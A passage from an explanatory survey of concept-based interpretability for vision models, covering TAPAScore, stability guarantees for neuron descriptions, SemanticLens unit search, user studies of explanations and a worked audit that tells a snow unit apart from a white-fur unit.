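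A unit could still match "striped belly" because it responds to the reeds where striped birds tend to sit. **TAPAScore** tests for this with pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, made with an image editor and checked with a classifier and by hand. When an edit changes a solid breast to a spotted one, the units matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The score is the average change in activation of the "spotted" units minus that of the "solid" units.

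Suppose that across 100 pairs, the "spotted" units switch on in 60 and off in 10, an average change of 0.5. The "solid" units switch off in 40 and on in 10, an average change of −0.3. The score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, out of a possible 2. The edits to everyday scenes only remove an object, such as an umbrella, so the maximum for those is 1.

Klotz and colleagues then compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. TAPAScore fell almost to zero for both controls, and the matching score also fell clearly. The monosemanticity score hardly changed, and the untrained SAE scored better than the trained ones on a measure of how well an SAE preserves neighbourhoods in activation space. A user who relied on either of these last two measures could mistake an untrained SAE for an interpretable one.

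SAEs that matched the labels better did not always respond better to the edits. On birds, one type of SAE matched the labels better as its dictionary grew to 2,048 units, but its TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate dictionary sizes. They tested sizes from 128 to 4,096, so this advice may not apply to much larger dictionaries trained on more varied images. All the SAEs also matched the bird attributes much less well than classifiers trained directly on the labels, so the embeddings contain information that no small group of units captures.

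### Would other probe images give another answer?

Even with a sound formula, a description might score highest only because of which probe images were used. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat choosing a description as machine learning in reverse, searching for the label that fits a fixed neuron rather than the network that fits given labels. This lets them adapt the theory of how well results on a sample carry over to new data.

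Their guarantee applies to methods that choose the best-scoring description from a fixed list, using probe images drawn independently from some population. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the choice satisfies:

*true score of the choice ≥ best true score on the list − 2r*

The true score is the one that the description would get on the whole population. For accuracy, with *m* descriptions and *n* images:

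*r = √(ln(2m/δ) / 2n)*

With 20,000 descriptions, 50,000 images and *δ* = 0.05, *r* is about 0.012, so the chosen description's accuracy is almost certainly within 0.024 of the best on the list. But accuracy hardly distinguishes between descriptions of a rarely active neuron, so a description can score this close to the best and still fit the neuron poorly.

For IoU, only images that activate the neuron or show the concept count towards *n*. If the neuron is active on 250 of the 50,000 images, *n* may be as low as 250, and *2r* grows to 0.33. The single labels that Mu and Andreas started from had an average IoU of only 0.059, so such a loose guarantee would not be useful. But the formula describes a worst case, and real errors can be much smaller. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, errors shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving the error takes about four times as many images.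 For a concept present in one image in a thousand, IoU and precision converged much faster than AUC and recall.

The guarantee covers only sampling error. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in an X-ray model that supposedly detects cloudy areas in the lungs but really responds to one hospital's markings. If the two always occur together in the population, "cloudy lungs" can have a high true score and satisfy the guarantee. The result also takes the concept vector as given, so it doesn't account for CLIP's mistakes.

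To see how much a description depends on the sample, Yan and colleagues use **bootstrapping**. They draw a new set of images from the probe set, equal to it in size and with repeats allowed, so some images appear several times and others not at all. They run the description method on the new set, and do this 100 times. They then give the user a set of candidate descriptions, adding the most frequent first until the set covers at least 95 of the runs. If the method returned "river" in 60 runs, "lake" in 25, "kayaking" in 11 and "boat" in 4, the set would contain the first three.

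They prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right description. A description outside the set can have won only a few runs, which is unlikely if it is clearly better than its rivals. The proof assumes that the right description is on the list and beats all the others by a fixed margin. It also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same photographs, so any bias in the original probe set carries over to every run.

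On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection produced more stable and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect's candidate labels were more varied and included words as abstract as "fostering" and "bibliographic", but they also included "birding" for a neuron where Network Dissection had missed that concept. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection benefits from using the location of the neuron's activity in the image. A long word list with many near-synonyms could also make the top label change more often. A stable method isn't necessarily accurate, since one that labelled every neuron "depictions" would be perfectly stable.

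### An accurate description of a unit that has no effect

All these tests compare a unit's activation with what is in the image. TAPAScore edits the image, but it also only measures whether the units respond. None of the tests measures how the rest of the network uses the activation. Suppose a unit's activation has a correlation of 1 with the presence of stripes, but its weight in every later layer is zero. "Stripes" would describe the unit perfectly, yet changing its activation from 0 to 10 would not change the "zebra" score.

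Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish input-based descriptions, which cover the link between the image and a unit's activation, from output-based descriptions, which cover the link between the activation and the model's output. They consider both equally important. Testing an output-based description requires changing the unit's activation while leaving the others alone, then running the remaining layers and comparing the results. The simplest version is to switch the unit off, but *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that this measures how important the unit is, not whether its description is correct.

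The two kinds of description may also need different words. Unit 483 responds to water that isn't blue and contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". Someone told only what the unit responds to would have to guess which classes it favours.

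## Choosing a form of explanation and combining all three

The best form of explanation depends on the question:

| Question | Best form | What it requires | Main ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model use this known concept? | A concept direction, tested for its effect on the class | Pictures with and without the concept, and access to activations and gradients | The direction may include things that usually accompany the concept |
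| What does the model use that nobody listed? | Prototypes of its predictions, shown as training images | Training images, relevance scores and a person to inspect the results | The images may share several properties |
| Is this prediction unusual? | The same prototypes, with a distance or likelihood | Enough training predictions for each class | An unusual prediction may be right, and a typical one may rest on the wrong evidence |
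| Which of 10,000 units concern skin colour? | Text descriptions, or a text search over the units | Example images for every unit, and a model like CLIP that covers the subject | A match describes a unit's examples, not its effect on a class |

Other forms can sometimes do the same job less well. A user could look for units about skin colour by inspecting their example images, but at ten seconds per unit, 10,000 units would take about 28 hours. If a text search finds no matching unit, the model may still represent the concept as a direction. Poeta and colleagues describe a method called Net2Vec, which identified concepts better from a combination of channels than from any single one.

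For a known concept, the user may not need to look inside the model. CaCE, another method in the survey, compares the model's output on versions of an image with and without the concept. This measures the concept's effect on the class directly, but it requires an image generator that can remove the concept without changing anything else. It also doesn't show where in the model the effect arises.

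Inspecting prototypes takes time but reduces the reviewing needed later. Dreyer and colleagues point out for PCX that once someone has examined the prototypes of a class, a program can match new predictions to them. A reviewer then only has to look at outliers and at predictions that match a prototype already known to be faulty, such as the watermarked cartons.

Practical limits may rule out some forms. Poeta and colleagues advise users to ask first whether they can modify the model, and then whether they have images labelled with relevant concepts. Someone auditing a finished model can't build prototypical parts into it, and users without labelled images have to start with prototypes or a learned dictionary.

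### Searching a model's units by text

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, make units searchable through their example images. Their method, **SemanticLens**, has three steps:

1. **Collect examples.** For each unit, the method finds about 30 top-activating images and crops them to the parts that contributed to the activation.
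2. **Embed them.** CLIP or a similar model turns each crop into a vector. The average of these vectors, *u*, represents the unit.
3. **Search.** The same model turns the user's query into a vector *t*, and the method ranks the units by their similarity to it.

The ranking uses cosine similarity and subtracts a baseline:

*score = cos(t, u) − cos(t₀, u)*

Here *t₀* is the vector for an empty text prompt. Suppose one unit has a similarity of 0.31 to "dark skin" and 0.22 to the empty prompt, while another has 0.33 and 0.29. The first unit ranks higher, with a score of 0.09 against 0.04, because the second is similar to almost any text. The query can also be a photograph.

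Dreyer and colleagues used a text search for "person" on a ResNet50 and found neurons that they interpreted as "hijab" and "dark skin". Relevance scores then showed that the network used the "dark skin" neuron to recognize steel drums. This could be a fairness problem, but neither step measured what happens when only the skin colour changes. Confirming it would take pictures of the same drum with players of different skin colours.

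Averaging the examples can hide a polysemantic unit. If half of a unit's examples have the vector (1, 0), for cats, and half have (0, 1), for cars, the average is (0.5, 0.5). Its cosine similarity to "cat" is only 0.71, so the unit may rank below others that respond to something vaguely catlike. To detect such units, Dreyer and colleagues divide the examples into two clusters and measure how different they are. In studies with more than 218 participants, their measures of how clear, similar or polysemantic the examples looked correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. These measures can help a user decide which search results to inspect more closely, but they describe only the example images, not the unit's weaker activations.

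SemanticLens can also help users find concepts that nobody listed. For the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues wrote down valid concepts, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and compared them with the units that mattered for the class. Some of these units matched none of the labels, which narrowed down what to inspect. Their example images showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. TCAV would have missed these concepts unless the user had thought to test for them.

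They then generated pictures that showed an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart, but no ox. The network's "ox" scores separated these pictures from those of real oxen with an AUC above 0.98 for each concept. When the pictures combined all three concepts, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. A user who tested each concept separately could have concluded that none of the three mattered much.

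In an audit of 26 ImageNet classes, predictions for every class relied partly on spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". These results depend on what the user counts as valid, and using the background isn't always a mistake. But the results suggest that an audit limited to the object will usually be incomplete.

Deleting a faulty unit may not fix the model. In a skin cancer classifier, Dreyer and colleagues identified 40 of 512 neurons related to artifacts such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They deleted these neurons and, in a separate test, retrained the model on images with artifacts added at random. Both methods raised accuracy on clean images, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. But when they tinted the test images red, the model with the deleted neurons still lost more than 20% of its accuracy on images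 without melanoma. Only retraining greatly reduced this sensitivity. The remaining neurons probably still carried information about redness that the search had missed.

### What users of a bird app wanted

All of these methods assume that people can understand the result. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one that developed TCAV, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sounds, for *Help Me Help the AI*. They chose participants with different levels of knowledge about birds and AI, and each interview lasted about an hour.

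Participants saw three real identifications by the app. One was correct, one was a mistake that a person might make, and one was a mistake that a person wouldn't make. Each came with four kinds of explanation, in random order:

- A heatmap over the photograph.
- Similar photographs from the training data.
- A list of concepts in words, such as "long beak", with a number for each.
- Prototypes, with boxes linking parts of the photograph to parts of other birds.

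Fourteen of the 20 participants picked prototypes as their favourite. They liked seeing which parts matched, and several said this was how birdwatchers think or teach one another. Many found the heatmaps too coarse because they mostly highlighted the whole bird. The concept lists were also popular, but participants found labels such as "white body" too general and the numbers hard to interpret.

Some prototypes were ambiguous, however. One participant had to compare the prototype with the photograph to work out what it stood for, and another suggested adding a description. Kim and colleagues therefore propose combining prototypes with text. The app would draw boxes on the user's photograph, and tapping a box would show the prototype with a short description of the property it illustrates, such as "white stripes across the folded wing".

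The explanations were mock-ups, because Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models. The study therefore shows which explanations people found appealing, but not whether they were faithful or helped anyone predict the app's answers. The participants' aims also differed from those of an auditor. Fourteen wanted to use explanations to improve their birdwatching, while seven mentioned deciding when to trust the app. A clear picture of a wing bar might teach someone to recognize a bird even if the model had identified it from the branch behind it.

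One participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would mislead learners. The EPIC study by Borycki and colleagues supports this concern, since its participants recognized fewer than half of the model's mistakes.

### Preference, recognition and prediction

Other user studies measure different things, so their results are hard to combine. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) asks volunteers to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements about text explanations.

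Volunteers can easily reject an explanation for the label "foxglove" that mentions medicinal teas, because no photograph shows this. But they must also judge the statement that there is a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction. They can't do this from the image and text alone, because a plausible reason may have played no part in the model's decision.

Elisha and colleagues tested recognition with 58 participants. Each saw an image with one concept highlighted and matched that concept to one of five candidates from the same class, each illustrated with typical examples. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Participants also described the concepts they recognized in one or two words, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were. The two tasks complement each other, because people could all match snowy patches correctly but describe them differently,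 as "snow", "white" or "winter".

A third kind of study tests whether people can predict the model's answers. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants first study images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predict its answers on new images without explanations. A control group never sees explanations. This group is essential because people can predict many answers without understanding how the model works. If the model is 80% accurate, someone who always names the object correctly will predict 80% of its answers.

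*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) compares heatmaps, concepts and prototypes for bird images, and adds interactive versions. Users can hover over a prototype to see the name of the bird part, or change an attribute of the bird and see how the prediction changes. Changing an attribute lets them test a guess about the model instead of only judging whether it sounds right.

No study seems to directly compare directions, prototypes and text descriptions of the same units. Kim and colleagues come close, but they didn't include a concept direction, and their text listed reasons for a prediction instead of describing units. Such a comparison would be difficult because people need a name, example images or a score to make sense of a direction, so the test would partly measure one of the other forms. Poeta and colleagues also note that human evaluations lack standard protocols, and that results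 can depend on question wording and interface design.

### A worked audit: snow or white fur?

The three forms can also support one another in a single investigation. In a hypothetical example, a user is auditing a wildlife classifier and has trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one of its layers. A prototype for the class "wolf" relies heavily on one SAE unit, and the nearest training images show pale wolves in winter landscapes.

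The prototype has drawn attention to a unit that nobody had thought to check. Its images suggest that the unit responds to either snow or white fur, but almost every image shows both, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

The user turns the two ideas into text descriptions and tests them on 200 new photographs, which people have labelled for snow and white fur. The unit is active on 40 of them:

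| Description | Images that show it | Active images among these | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 50 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| White fur | 30 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

"Snow" fits better overall, although "white fur" has higher precision. But of the 40 images that activate the unit, 36 show snow and 24 show white fur, so at least 20 must show both. Much of the apparent match with fur could therefore come from snow, or the other way round. The user should also look at the exceptions. If the 14 snowy images that leave the unit inactive all show distant mountains, "snow on the ground nearby" would be a better description.

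To separate the two properties, the user edits a set of photographs so that each appears in four versions. The average activations are:

| | White fur | No white fur |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| No snow | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Adding snow raises the activation by 3.9 when there is white fur and by 4.3 when there isn't, an average of 4.1. Adding white fur raises it by 0.4 with snow and by 0.8 without, an average of 0.6. The unit responds mainly to snow, and white fur has a small effect of its own. This test was possible because the descriptions identified the two properties to vary.

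None of this shows that the classifier uses the unit to recognize wolves. The user therefore takes 200 photographs of wolves and calculates the directional derivative of the "wolf" score along the unit's direction. The derivative is positive for 170 of them, a share of 0.85. This suggests that the classifier uses the unit for this class, although, as with TCAV, the share does not measure the size of the effect.

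Several results could still overturn this reading:

| Conclusion | What would overturn it |
|---|---|
| The unit responds to snow | Salt flats, white sand or fog activate it just as strongly |
| Snow matters more than white fur | The difference disappears in unedited photographs of dark animals on snow and white animals on grass |
| The class "wolf" uses the unit | Random directions also have a positive derivative for about 85% of the photographs, or switching the unit off leaves the scores almost unchanged |
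| Snow affects the "wolf" score through this unit | Replacing the snow lowers the score, but restoring the unit's activation doesn't raise it again |

The last test measures how much of the image's effect on the class score passes through the unit. Suppose a photograph has a "wolf" score of 8.0, which falls to 5.5 when the user replaces the snow with grass. The user then runs the grass version again, but sets the unit to the activation it had with snow. If the score rises to 7.5, the unit accounts for 2.0 of the 2.5 points lost, or 80%. If it stays at 5.5, the snow affects the score through other units.

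A lower score may not change the predicted label, so the user should check both the score and the label. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for sets of concepts that are sufficient for a prediction and for sets whose removal would change it. In its examples, "harbour" was sufficient for a picture of a ship and "forest" for one of a deer. An image can have more than one sufficient set. For the label "wolf", the animal's ears and muzzle might be one such set and snow another.

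The user therefore also needs pictures of snow without wolves. Even if the model doesn't label an empty snowfield "wolf", snow could still contribute to that label in combination with something else, as the combined pictures for "ox" showed. The user could then try pictures of a snowy pine forest and a husky in the snow.
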